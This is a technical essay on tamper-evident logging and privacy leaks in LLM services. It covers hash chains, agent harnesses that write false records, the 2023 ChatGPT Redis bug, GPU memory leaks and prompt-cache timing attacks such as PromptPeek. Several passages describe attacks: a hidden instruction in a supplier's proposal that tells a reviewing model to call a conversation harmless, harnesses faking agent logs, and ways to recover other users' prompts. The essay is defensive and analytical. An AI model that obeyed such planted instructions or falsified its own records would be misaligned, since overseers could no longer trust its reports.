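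Signing can't recover a lost record. If a record is lost before the software signs it, the remaining log still passes every check. A loss after signing makes the check fail, so records dropped by an overloaded server look like the result of a break-in.

An LLM application that handles ten thousand requests a month will never reach these speeds. The figures matter more for machines where AI agents run programs for hours and a company may want the operating system's own record of what the agents did.

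### Proving that one entry is in the log

To prove that an old entry belongs to a hash chain, a company has to supply a hash for every entry after it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that this would take about 800 megabytes for a typical entry in a log of 80 million. The paper arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree instead, which cuts the proof to about 3 kilobytes.

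In a Merkle tree, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries:

- left = H(H(e1), H(e2))
- right = H(H(e3), H(e4))
- root = H(left, right)

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and two hashes, H(e1) and right. The auditor hashes entry 2, combines that hash with H(e1) to get left, combines left with right, and compares the result with the root. The auditor learns nothing about the text of the other three entries, unless one is short enough to guess from its hash.

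Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The Agent Flight Recorder builds a new tree for every 100 records, so its proofs need seven hashes plus the root of the previous batch.

A tree also lets the operator prove that today's log still contains yesterday's. If the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today, today's root is H(yesterday's root, the hash for entries 5 to 8). An auditor who kept yesterday's root needs only that second hash to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes both kinds of proof for public logs whose readers don't trust the operator.

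These proofs reveal tampering only if someone requests and checks them. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper freely with the entries under it. Auditors don't have to check every root, but the operator shouldn't be able to predict which ones they will skip.

### Witnesses who keep the latest root

A company can also keep two logs. It could show a regulator a version without the email to the outside address, and show the customer's lawyers the complete one. Each version would have a valid chain and a valid tree, so the regulator and the lawyers could detect the difference only by comparing the roots of their trees.

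A witness is somebody outside the company who keeps the latest root, so that all readers can check their copy against the same value. The witness doesn't need to see any prompts, because a root is only 32 bytes and reveals almost nothing about the entries. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers pass roots to each other or that the operator publish them, for instance in a newspaper.

The Agent Flight Recorder publishes a root on a public blockchain after every 100 records. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions and counted how often the recorder's checks noticed:

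| Change | Chain only | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and published root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second, rebuilt log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last record, because the recorder stores each record's hash in the one that follows. The 100% in the middle column applies only when someone changes a record and leaves the tree alone. An editor who also rebuilds the tree produces the second log in the last row, which only the published root exposed. There were no false alarms, but these were single runs on artificial data.

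In measurements by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record, and plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The protection therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, too little to notice beside a model call, although the paper describes the totals as what the system "adds". About one record in a hundred takes some 30 milliseconds, because the software has to prepare the blockchain entry. Publishing the roots for 100,000 records would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, at an assumed exchange rate.

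A published root doesn't protect records written after it. At one record a second, an intruder has up to 100 seconds to rewrite the current batch before the recorder publishes its root. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds and raise the cost to about $23. Evolving keys would cover most of the remaining gap, because they seal each record as the machine writes it. The operator can also delay publication, so somebody has to watch for late roots.

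Few companies need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and that an agreed auditor or timestamping service may be cheaper for two companies that trust the same one. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who have not agreed on a neutral witness. They didn't test the alternatives. A hospital could email its root to its auditor every evening, though the day's entries would be unprotected until then.

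### Deleting text without breaking the log

Erasing a patient's sentence from a chained log would break the hashes, so a hospital has to keep the text itself out of the chain. The log stores a commitment instead, which is a hash that fixes the text without revealing it:

c = H(salt, text)

The salt is a long random value, new for each text. The hospital stores the text and the salt in a separate database, encrypted under a key that it uses for nothing else. When the text must be deleted, the hospital destroys it along with the salt and the key. The commitment stays in the log, so every hash in the chain and the tree still matches.

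The salt has to stay out of the log, because anyone who had the salt could test guesses against the commitment. Once the hospital destroys the salt, nobody can confirm even a correct guess.

The logging software should split each entry into fields and give each field its own salt, key and commitment. The hospital has to keep the symptoms reported by the patient who asked it to erase her data in June 2028, but delete her remark about her sister and her husband. If one commitment covers the whole message, the hospital can't delete the remark and still prove what she wrote about her chest. With separate commitments, it can erase her name and the remark and still prove the rest.

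| Question | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an entry here, with this time and software version? | Provable | Provable |
| Are the other entries unchanged? | Provable | Provable |
| What did the deleted text contain? | Provable | Not provable |
| Is somebody's own copy of the text genuine? | Provable | Provable only if that person also kept the salt |

The last row can hurt the patient as well as the hospital. If she later sues and has a screenshot of her message, she can't use the log to show that the screenshot is genuine. The hospital could give her the text and its salt before deleting them, so that she can prove the message is genuine herself.

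The Agent Flight Recorder separates text from log in a similar way, but it would need two changes before a hospital could rely on it for erasure. Its published design hashes the text without a salt, so somebody who knows most of a record could guess the rest. It also derives each record's encryption key from a batch key, and the batch key from one master secret. Deleting a single record's key achieves nothing, because the software can derive it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the batch key has to be deleted or replaced, but the software can derive that key again from the master secret. Random keys would be simpler, and a 32-byte key and a 32-byte salt for each of a million fields take up 64 megabytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, since this depends partly on whether the remaining metadata can identify the person.

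A company could also misuse this method to delete embarrassing evidence, so the log should have a new entry for every deletion, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it.

Crosby and Wallach's design also lets a company prove that it deleted only what its rules allowed. Each entry has a label, such as "must keep", which is included in the tree's hashes. The company can then remove whole branches and prove that they contained no entry with that label. When Crosby and Wallach kept only the events from one computer, they removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree. However, the software has to attach the label when it writes the entry, so this doesn't help with an entry that becomes important only after a complaint.

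### What an intact chain proves

An intact chain, checked against a root from an outside witness, proves that nobody has changed the log since the witness received the root. It doesn't prove that the entries were true when the software wrote them, or that the software recorded every event.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for AI agents. An agent's record usually comes from its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. If the harness is faulty or designed to deceive, the record is unreliable. They added a hash chain to the harness aider and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

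The team also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from another company reached the same conclusion, but no human reviewer checked this finding.

Software can also produce a misleading log without anyone intending it. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the SWE-agent harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap occurred in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The records looked complete, and the team noticed the gaps only because it had a second source.

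### Careful readers and a second record

A careful reader might be expected to spot a false record. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks and gave the records to three AI models and a group of volunteers. With the record, the models correctly named the fault that the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. With only the final code, they managed 17% at most. So the records were useful. But when the team altered 115 of them in one place each, most readers noticed half of the changes or fewer:

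| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most changes mainly because it tended to flag logs whether or not they had been altered. The team had refined its alterations until a strong model couldn't pick out the altered copy, so cruder edits would be easier to detect. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their quotations that rested on anything besides the agent's own words.

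The team solved this by keeping a second record, a ledger that the harness can't write to. One program sits between the harness and the model and logs every request and reply. Another logs each process that starts and each file that changes. A simple script then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appears only in the harness's record was invented or altered.

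The fairest test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, for which the team fixed the rules in advance. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. In the 84 unaltered records, it flagged no invented text and reported only real gaps in SWE-agent's records. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions the team had named beforehand. The team reduced the 37 to one by adding exceptions after seeing the records, so the later test is more convincing.

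Dai and colleagues also gave an AI attacker the rules and asked it to insert text that the script would miss. The script caught every new sentence but missed all 35 attempts to repeat a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. After a small change, it caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

A harness that falsifies what the model receives as well as the record is harder to catch, because the false text also passes through the ledger. In one experiment, the harness changed failed test results to passes before the model received them. The message log contained the false result, but the process log had the real exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

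The ledger is only as trustworthy as the person who runs it. To check theirs, the team retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, which matched the ledger exactly. A customer with zero data retention gives up this outside evidence, but could have a different company run the ledger or send a root of it to a witness every few minutes.

The coding tasks took seven minutes at most and all had one operator, and the script needed separate rules for each harness's file format. An assistant that runs for days and uses outside services would be harder to check. But a company can start by comparing the assistant's log with the mail server's.

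### Text that strangers wrote

Most of the text in a prompt log comes from outsiders, such as users, websites and suppliers who send proposals. A hash chain can reveal later changes to this text, but not whether the text was true when it was logged, so an investigator has to distinguish between "someone wrote this" and "this is true".

A message saying that the bank's security team was authorised to test its own payment system isn't enough for a reviewer to close the case, because a thief with the bank's key could type the same message. The reviewer should confirm the authorisation with the bank, or rely on an approval that the requester couldn't have written. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that a record of human approval contain a digital signature tied to the specific action, not just a name.

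A prompt can also imitate a log entry. If a user types a line break followed by "14:02 Transfer approved by duty manager", a viewer that shows raw text may display it as a separate entry. The software should store each prompt as a single field and show it clearly as quoted text. Separate fields also make searching easier. In the Agent Flight Recorder tests, a text search for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one.

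If a company uses a language model to read its logs, the hidden paragraph in the supplier's proposal could mislead that model as it misled the assistant. The paragraph could include a second instruction telling any model that reviews the conversation to report it as harmless. If the reviewing model can also send email, it could leak other customers' prompts from the log.

When Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 only what had happened in a run, it repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. When they asked whether the record was faithful, it flagged all 14. An investigator who asks a model for a summary should therefore ask separately what in the record might be false. The study didn't test hidden instructions.

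The reviewing model should have no tools and no power to close an alert or delete an entry. It should read one conversation at a time, so a hidden instruction in one can't affect its judgement of the others. Investigators can check its conclusions against records that outsiders can't write to, such as the list of tools that ran and the mail server's log.

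## The 2023 ChatGPT bug that showed users other people's chats

Dai and colleagues could catch false records because they had a second record to compare them with. In March 2023, OpenAI needed a similar comparison to work out which ChatGPT users had received strangers' data, but it could only partly determine this from its logs.

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their chat history. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's history if both were active at about the same time. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and then found that the same bug might have shown some subscribers' payment details to other subscribers. These included names, email and billing addresses, and the type, last four digits and expiry date of a credit card, but never the full card number.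 Some confirmation emails for new subscriptions went to the wrong people, and the page for managing a subscription could display another subscriber's details.

### How a cancelled request shifted the replies

ChatGPT's servers cache user information in Redis, an in-memory data store, so that they don't have to query the main database for every request. They connect to Redis through the open-source library redis-py, which keeps a pool of open connections. Each request takes a connection from the pool, sends a command, reads the reply and returns the connection, which may then be used for a different user's request.

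Redis answers commands in the order they arrive and doesn't label its replies to show which command each one answers, so the library treats the next reply as the answer to the command it has just sent. If the application cancelled a request after sending the command but before reading the reply, as a program might when a user closes the page, the connection went back into the pool with an unread reply still on it.

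In this invented example, four users' requests use the same connection one after another:

| Command sent | Reply the library reads | Reply left waiting | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's chat titles, then cancelled | None | Anna's titles | Nothing |
| Ben's chat titles | Anna's titles | Ben's titles | Anna's titles |
| Chloe's billing details | Ben's titles | Chloe's billing details | An error |
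| Dev's billing details | Chloe's billing details | Dev's billing details | Chloe's billing details |

Chloe gets an error because the server expected billing details and received a list of titles. OpenAI says most misdirected replies caused errors like this. Data reached a stranger only when it happened to match the type the server expected. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI changed its server in a way that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made this rare fault more common.

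Three days earlier, the programmer drago-balto (2023) had publicly reported the fault in *Off by 1*, with a short script that stores the word "foo" under the name foo and "bar" under the name bar. The script asks for foo, cancels after a thousandth of a second, then asks for bar and receives "foo". It next sends a ping, a command that checks whether the server is alive, and gets the answer False. When it asks for foo again, it gets "PONG", the delayed answer to the ping. The connection stays one reply behind until something closes it, so a single cancellation can misdirect many replies. To fix this, drago-balto proposed closing the connection whenever a request is cancelled.

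OpenAI wrote that the bug appeared only when the library was used with Redis Cluster, which spreads data over several servers. That seems too narrow, since drago-balto's script used the ordinary client. OpenAI also wrote that the bug was fixed, but the library's first repair, in version 4.5.3, covered only commands sent in batches. In redis-py's *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open*, drago-balto showed that single commands could still receive the wrong reply, using a small program that delayed traffic by a tenth of a second so that the cancellation always triggered the bug. Version 4.5.4 passed the same test. OSV's *CVE-2023-28859* (2023), which covers this remaining leak, lists 4.4.4 and 4.5.4 as the repaired versions, so applications on older versions should upgrade.

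OSV's entry for the original flaw, *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The rating reflects how hard the flaw is to exploit on purpose, because an attacker can't choose whose data arrives. It is a poor guide to the harm done when a service with millions of users triggers the flaw by accident.

### The 1.2% and the regulators

OpenAI said payment details might have been visible for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time that day. It gave no figure for the exposed chat titles, which free users could also see.

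It also gave no total, but regulators published counts for two countries. OpenAI notified 440 people in Italy, and Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI* (2023) reports 687 affected users in South Korea. If all of these people were part of the 1.2%, that group had at least 1,127 people, and at least about 94,000 subscribers were active during the nine hours.

South Korea's privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $3,000, for not reporting the leak to it, but did not find that OpenAI had neglected its duty to protect the data. Italy's regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, found in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) that OpenAI should have reported the leak to Italy as well. OpenAI had told the Irish regulator on 23 March 2023 and assumed that Ireland would pass the news on, but OpenAI did not yet have an Irish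 company. The Italian fine of €15 million also covered other matters, including the legal basis for training models on personal data.

The Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It held that Italy should have handed the case to the Irish regulator in February 2024, when Ireland recognised OpenAI's new Irish company as its base in the EU. The court didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the rules. The law firm Advant Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up that question (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

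### What the logs could and couldn't show

OpenAI searched its logs with a program to check that every message was available only to the right user. Such a search can find a conversation saved under the wrong account, but probably not a title that briefly appeared on a stranger's screen, because servers don't normally keep a copy of each page they send.

To decide whom to notify, OpenAI combined several sources of data that it didn't name. Ordinary logs don't help much with this. Suppose an investigator wants to know what Dev saw. The web server's log shows that Dev opened the billing page, with a success code. A log of Redis commands, if there is one, records a request for Dev's billing details. Both entries are accurate, but neither shows that Dev received Chloe's details. The misdirected emails are easier to trace if the company keeps copies, since each copy contains both the recipient's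 address and the other customer's card digits.

Without a record of who received what, a company can usually count only the people whose data was at risk. Fewer will have had their data sent to a stranger, and fewer still will have had it read by one. OpenAI's 1.2% figure is for subscribers at risk. The company also said it believed the number whose data was actually revealed was "extremely low", but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

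The same gap makes it hard to say when the leak began. The faulty library was in use before 1 a.m. on 20 March, and OpenAI accepted that earlier leaks were possible, though it had confirmed none. The lack of confirmed cases is reassuring only if OpenAI's older logs would have revealed them. OpenAI later improved its logging to detect such leaks and confirm that they had stopped, which suggests that the earlier logging wasn't good enough to do either.

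A useful log for finding these leaks records two identifiers for each reply, one for the user who made the request and one for the owner of the data in the reply. Searching for entries where the two differ would give an exact list of the leaks. The log doesn't need any text, and with 16 bytes for each identifier, a million replies a day take up 32 megabytes. The software has to copy the owner's identifier from the data it received. If it copies the identifier from the request instead, both identifiers will be the requester's and the search will miss the leak. Similarly, a Copilot log built from the assistant's citations would omit the files it read but didn't cite.

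### Memory that a GPU doesn't clear

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have small areas of fast working memory. In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that on some GPUs one program could read data another had left in this memory. The attack program in its report, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), has fewer than ten lines of code and needs no special permissions, only access to the same GPU.

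On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the program collected about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a task. One question to a model with seven billion parameters leaked about 181 megabytes, because the model has roughly 33 layers and each runs as a separate task.

Most of this is fragments of the calculation, but they are enough to identify which public model the victim is using. The attacker then waits for the last layer, where the GPU chooses the next word by multiplying a 4-kilobyte list of numbers by a table of about 128 megabytes (both sizes are approximate). The list is small enough to steal whole and the table is part of the published model, so the attacker can repeat the multiplication and recover the victim's reply one word at a time, with occasional gaps, repeats or words of similar meaning.

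For the demonstration, the researchers replaced the multiplication routine in llama.cpp, a popular free program for running models, with a more conventional one that suited the attack. They thought cloud companies were unlikely to let customers share a GPU in the way the attack requires, though they couldn't confirm it. The risk is greater on shared servers at universities or small companies.

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Nvidia, whose chips run most commercial LLM services, confirmed that its devices were not affected. By January 2024 Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked, and a Qualcomm update covered only some devices. In *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD offers a new operating mode that, on supported products, stops programs from running side by side and clears memory between them. AMD's *Uninitialized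 GPU Register Access*, a notice about a related leak, describes the same kind of mode and warns that it is off by default, so the setting is worth checking on any AMD GPU shared between users.

The GPU doesn't log these reads, so nobody can tell afterwards whether a theft took place. Investigators wouldn't have even the incomplete records that OpenAI had in 2023.

### A status page that displayed prompts

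DeepSeek's open database held old conversations, while some llama.cpp servers exposed prompts they were still processing. llama.cpp can handle several requests at once, each in its own slot, and its /slots web address shows developers what each slot is doing. In March 2025 the security firm UpGuard found that anyone on the internet could open this address on some servers and read the prompts.

UpGuard counted about 400 exposed llama.cpp servers at any one time. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 4,234 on 20 April by looking up the program's name in a search engine for internet-connected devices. Such search engines can list servers that have gone offline, which may explain much of the difference. Neither figure is a count of servers that displayed prompts.

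According to the AI Incident Database's *public-facing HTTP API servers with insecure /slots configuration*, the prompts included hundreds of role-playing scenarios, some describing the sexual abuse of fictional children. The people who wrote them presumably expected them to be private.

No software malfunctioned here. llama.cpp's documentation described /slots as a debugging tool and strongly advised against enabling it in production. An operator can check a server in a minute by opening its /slots address from an outside network without a password. Again, the number of victims can't be determined unless the server keeps an access log, and even that would list only the visitors' addresses, not the prompts in the slots when they looked.

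### Answers to somebody else's question

A gateway can save money by storing replies and reusing them, but new questions rarely match old ones word for word. Some gateways therefore use a semantic cache, which turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The gateway compares each new question's embedding with the stored ones and returns the old reply if the similarity is above a threshold set by the operator.

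Suppose one bank customer asks, "Why was my card payment on 3 May refused?" and another asks the same about 5 May. The questions differ by one character, so their embeddings are probably almost the same, and the second customer may receive an explanation of the first customer's payment. A similarity threshold high enough to separate the two dates would also reject many of the paraphrases that the cache is meant to match. For example, a customer who asks, "How come the shop wouldn't take my card on the 3rd?" wants the first answer, but that wording is further from the original than the question about 5 May.

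Cache errors can add up unnoticed. If a hypothetical service receives 100,000 questions a day, answers 30% from the cache and gets 1% of those matches wrong, it gives 300 wrong answers a day. If one stored reply in ten contains personal details, about 30 of those answers reveal someone's details. The real rates depend on the threshold for a match and on how similar customers' questions are. An operator can measure its own error rate by also sending a random sample of the questions answered from the cache to the model and comparing the answers.

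All 300 look like successful cache hits in the log. The Redis bug caused errors that could have alerted an engineer, but a semantic cache is working as designed when it returns the wrong reply.

### Checking the owner when reading

Putting the user's identifier in the cache key, the usual way to separate users, would not have stopped the ChatGPT leak. The key is the name under which the software stores an item, so Ben's titles might be under "chats:ben" and Anna's under "chats:anna". Ben's request used the right key, and Redis found the right item, but the library gave him the reply meant for Anna.

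The server therefore has to check the reply itself. If each stored item contains its owner's identifier, the server can compare it with the logged-in user before showing anything. Ben's server would read a list marked "anna", discard it, close the connection and get Ben's titles from the main database. It would also log the mismatch, so the company would have a record of misdirected data that it would otherwise lack. After the leak, OpenAI added a check of this kind to make sure that data from Redis matches the user who requested it.

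The check has some weak points in the Redis case:

- The server must know who Ben is without asking Redis. If it looks up his login on the faulty connection, it may receive Anna's login and treat him as Anna. It would then show him her chats, and the owner check would pass. A signed token in Ben's browser that contains his identifier avoids this.
- A bare yes or no has no room for an owner. If the server asks whether Ben is an administrator and gets the "yes" meant for Anna, nothing looks wrong. Such answers need to be stored as small records with a name attached. The ping in drago-balto's script shows how easily a misplaced reply can turn into a believable "False".
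- Ben can still receive the wrong item of his own, such as an old list of titles. Storing the full key inside the item, and comparing that as well, catches this.

Programmers can also forget the comparison in one place out of hundreds. Encryption can enforce it, because some methods let software tie an encrypted item to an identifier, and decryption fails if the reader supplies a different one. If a server requested data for Ben and received Anna's item, it would get an error even if nobody had written a check.

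For a semantic cache, the gateway should store the owner with each reply and search only the replies that the current user may see. This prevents one customer from receiving another's details, but a customer can still get the reply to their own earlier question about a different date. It also reduces the savings, since customers no longer share replies. The gateway can still share replies to general questions, such as the bank's opening hours, if the model produced them without any private data in the prompt.

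Within a company, not every employee should have access to every cached answer. If a manager asks an assistant about planned redundancies and the cache keeps the answer, a colleague who can't open the source documents shouldn't get it by asking a similar question. The gateway has to store which documents the model read and check the colleague's access to them when the second question arrives, because permissions may have changed since the first.

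The equivalent rule for llama.cpp's status page would be to show a prompt only to the account that sent it or to an administrator. If all users share one key, the server can't tell them apart, so it would be sensible to leave prompts off the page.

Raw GPU memory doesn't record who owns the data in it, so the GPU has to clear it before another program can read it. Clearing and computing must be a single step. Trail of Bits found that one set of drivers for AMD's GPUs cleared the memory in a separate task after the computation, so an attacker's program could run between the two.

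## Timing attacks on shared prompt caches

A shared prompt cache leaks information through how soon each reply starts. This is less direct than the 2023 ChatGPT bug, which sent some users other people's data.

### Key/value tensors and prefix caching

A language model processes a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt and produces the first token of the reply. It then generates the remaining tokens one at a time. During prefill, the model calculates two sets of numbers for every token, the key and value tensors, which it needs to process later tokens. They take up roughly a megabyte per token, so a 2,000-token prompt occupies about two gigabytes of GPU memory.

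A token's tensors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin identically have identical tensors for the shared beginning, as *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains. With prefix caching, the server keeps the tensors from one request and reuses them for the next. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells the model to imagine it is an IT expert and asks how to install Windows. If another user sends the same request about Linux, the server only has to process the last word. If the two prompts differ in their first word, the server can't reuse any of the tensors.

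In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured the time saved by caching for a model with seven billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU. When two prompts shared their first 2,119 tokens, the first token of the reply took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it. With 1,447 shared tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds, so a shorter shared beginning leaves a smaller difference to detect.

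The server needs a quick way to find out whether it already has the tensors for a prompt. vLLM, a widely used free inference server, cuts each prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and calculates a chain of hashes:

- h(0) = H(block 0)
- h(j) = H(h(j−1), block j)

Each hash depends on everything before it, as in a tamper-evident log. The server looks up the hashes in order and reuses the stored tensors until a hash has no match. A prompt that matches an earlier one for 1,990 tokens reuses 124 whole blocks, or 1,984 tokens. SGLang, another free server, stores prompts in a tree and can match them down to a single token.

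### What a fast reply reveals

An unusually fast reply to a long prompt suggests that another customer on the same cache sent a prompt with the same beginning within the last few minutes or hours, but it doesn't identify that customer.

Confirming text that an attacker already has can still be valuable. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that someone with an alleged copy of a company's confidential instructions could check whether they are genuine and in use. The same test can show whether anyone is working on a particular contract or report, if the attacker has a copy.

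Reply times also vary with the network and the server's load, so one fast reply doesn't prove that someone else sent the same text. Sending the prompt again doesn't help, because the attacker's first attempt puts the text in the cache, and later replies will be fast whether or not anyone else sent it.

### An audit of 17 commercial providers

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether this was possible on real services (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They used two of their own accounts, a "victim" and an "attacker". The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker then sent one with the same first 95% and a different ending. For comparison, the attacker also sent random prompts that nobody could have sent before. The team timed 250 replies to each kind of prompt.

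The researchers compared reply times for repeated prompts with those for other prompts, using a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the time limit at which the shares of replies that arrived within it differ most between the two sets. If 80% of the replies to repeated prompts arrived within 200 milliseconds and 30% of the others did, the gap at that limit is 50 percentage points. The test counts only gaps where repeated prompts were faster. The researchers set the chance of a false alarm at one in 100 million, which requires a gap of about 28 points with 250 timings of each kind. The larger tests cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each on chat models.

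"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" detected caching at eight of the 17 providers it tested. At seven of those, customers in different organisations shared a cache: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented. That can still leak information between colleagues, for instance if an employee tests guesses about the chief executive's prompts.

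The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model. The list of seven therefore describes late 2024 and may not show which providers share caches now.

The test can also miss a cache. Gu and colleagues found no measurable difference in speed at DeepSeek, although the company had announced prompt caching and the cached-token counts in its replies confirmed it was working. The eight providers found to cache prompts are therefore a minimum. Gu and colleagues also used the cached-token counts to confirm that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

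They also tried and failed to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time. They couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token, and an error in one token prevents recovery of the tokens after it.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Recovering a prompt token by token makes an otherwise infeasible search possible. If a model's vocabulary has *V* tokens, there are *V*^*n* possible texts of *n* tokens, but an attacker who can confirm each token before moving on to the next needs at most *V* × *n* guesses. A cache that matches prompts in blocks removes most of this advantage, because the attacker learns nothing until every token in a block is right.

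The table uses Addagada's vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and a 16-token secret, the size of one vLLM block. It assumes the attacker already knows the text before the secret.

| What the attacker knows | Guesses if the cache matches single tokens | Guesses if it matches blocks of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the secret | 2.4 million | About 10^83 |
| Ten likely candidates for each token | 160 | 10^16 |
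| All but an eight-digit account number | Fewer than 100 million | 100 million |
| One particular account number to check | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows illustrate Addagada's objection to relying on block size. Many business prompts follow a template, such as "Show transactions for account … in …", that any user of the application can learn. If the attacker also knows the branch part of the account number, only 10,000 to a million possible account numbers may remain. Checking whether somebody has just asked about one account takes a single request, whatever the block size. An attacker with a list of account numbers could find out which customers a bank had been dealing with.

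Commercial providers also require a minimum length before they cache anything. Sun and colleagues found minimums of 256 and 1,024 tokens. An attacker who knows nothing about the start of a prompt could not feasibly guess that many tokens at once. But AI agents usually begin their prompts with long public instructions and tool descriptions. The researchers examined 17 such beginnings from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and every one had at least 1,559 tokens that an outsider could reproduce exactly. The minimum length therefore does not protect users of these agents, and whether an attack works depends on how finely the cache matches the private text that follows.

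### PromptPeek

Wu and colleagues reported in a paper at the NDSS security conference in February 2025 that their attack, PromptPeek, recovered all or part of 95% to 99% of prompts. The attack uses the order in which replies come back, not how long each one takes. SGLang's scheduler serves waiting requests in order of how much of each is already in the cache, so a correct guess is served earlier. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggests likely next tokens, and the attacker sends these guesses surrounded by filler requests.

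The suggestions greatly affect the number of guesses needed. Over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but unusual words took many more. One token, "Frank" from "Frankish Kingdom", took 4,093 guesses when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt and 24 with some background knowledge. In a prompt template for a fitness plan, 60 guesses revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height.

PromptPeek's success rates include partial recoveries. Without background knowledge, it recovered 899 of 1,000 short instructions in full. Of 180 longer and messier prompts from a prompt marketplace, it recovered 56 in full and 102 in part, and failed on 22. The guess counts also exclude filler requests. The test server handled up to 16 requests at once, and each batch of guesses needed more than 16 filler requests both before and after it, or at least 34 in total.

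PromptPeek also depends on several assumptions:

- The server shares its cache among users and serves the best-matching requests first.
- The attacker knows how the server splits text into tokens, which providers often publish.
- The attacker's guesses reach the machine that holds the victim's tensors. The experiment had one GPU, while a large provider has many.
- The victim's tensors stay in memory until the attacker has finished.

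To test the last of these, the team simulated up to 1,000 users. The attack worked equally well with up to about 200 users. Beyond that, it recovered shorter and shorter pieces because new requests pushed the victim's tensors out of memory. Each simulated user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request a second. A popular service receives far more requests, but it also has far more memory.

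### Busy servers and near-perfect attacks

Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured how reliable the timing signal remains when other people use the server. The server ran vLLM with an eight-billion-parameter model on a small Nvidia machine and handled requests from real users throughout. The experiment repeatedly timed a prompt before and after it was cached, while programs added more traffic.

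The average timing difference between cached and uncached replies, relative to their normal variation, fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two such programs were running. Adding more had no clear further effect. In a larger experiment, Abu Bakar counted how often the cached request in a pair was faster. The last column below is calculated from those rates, assuming that errors in different pairs are independent.

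| Added traffic | Cached request faster | Majority of nine pairs correct | Pairs needed for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 89.5% | About 15 |
| During about 61% of the test | 52.5% | 56.2% | About 1,100 |
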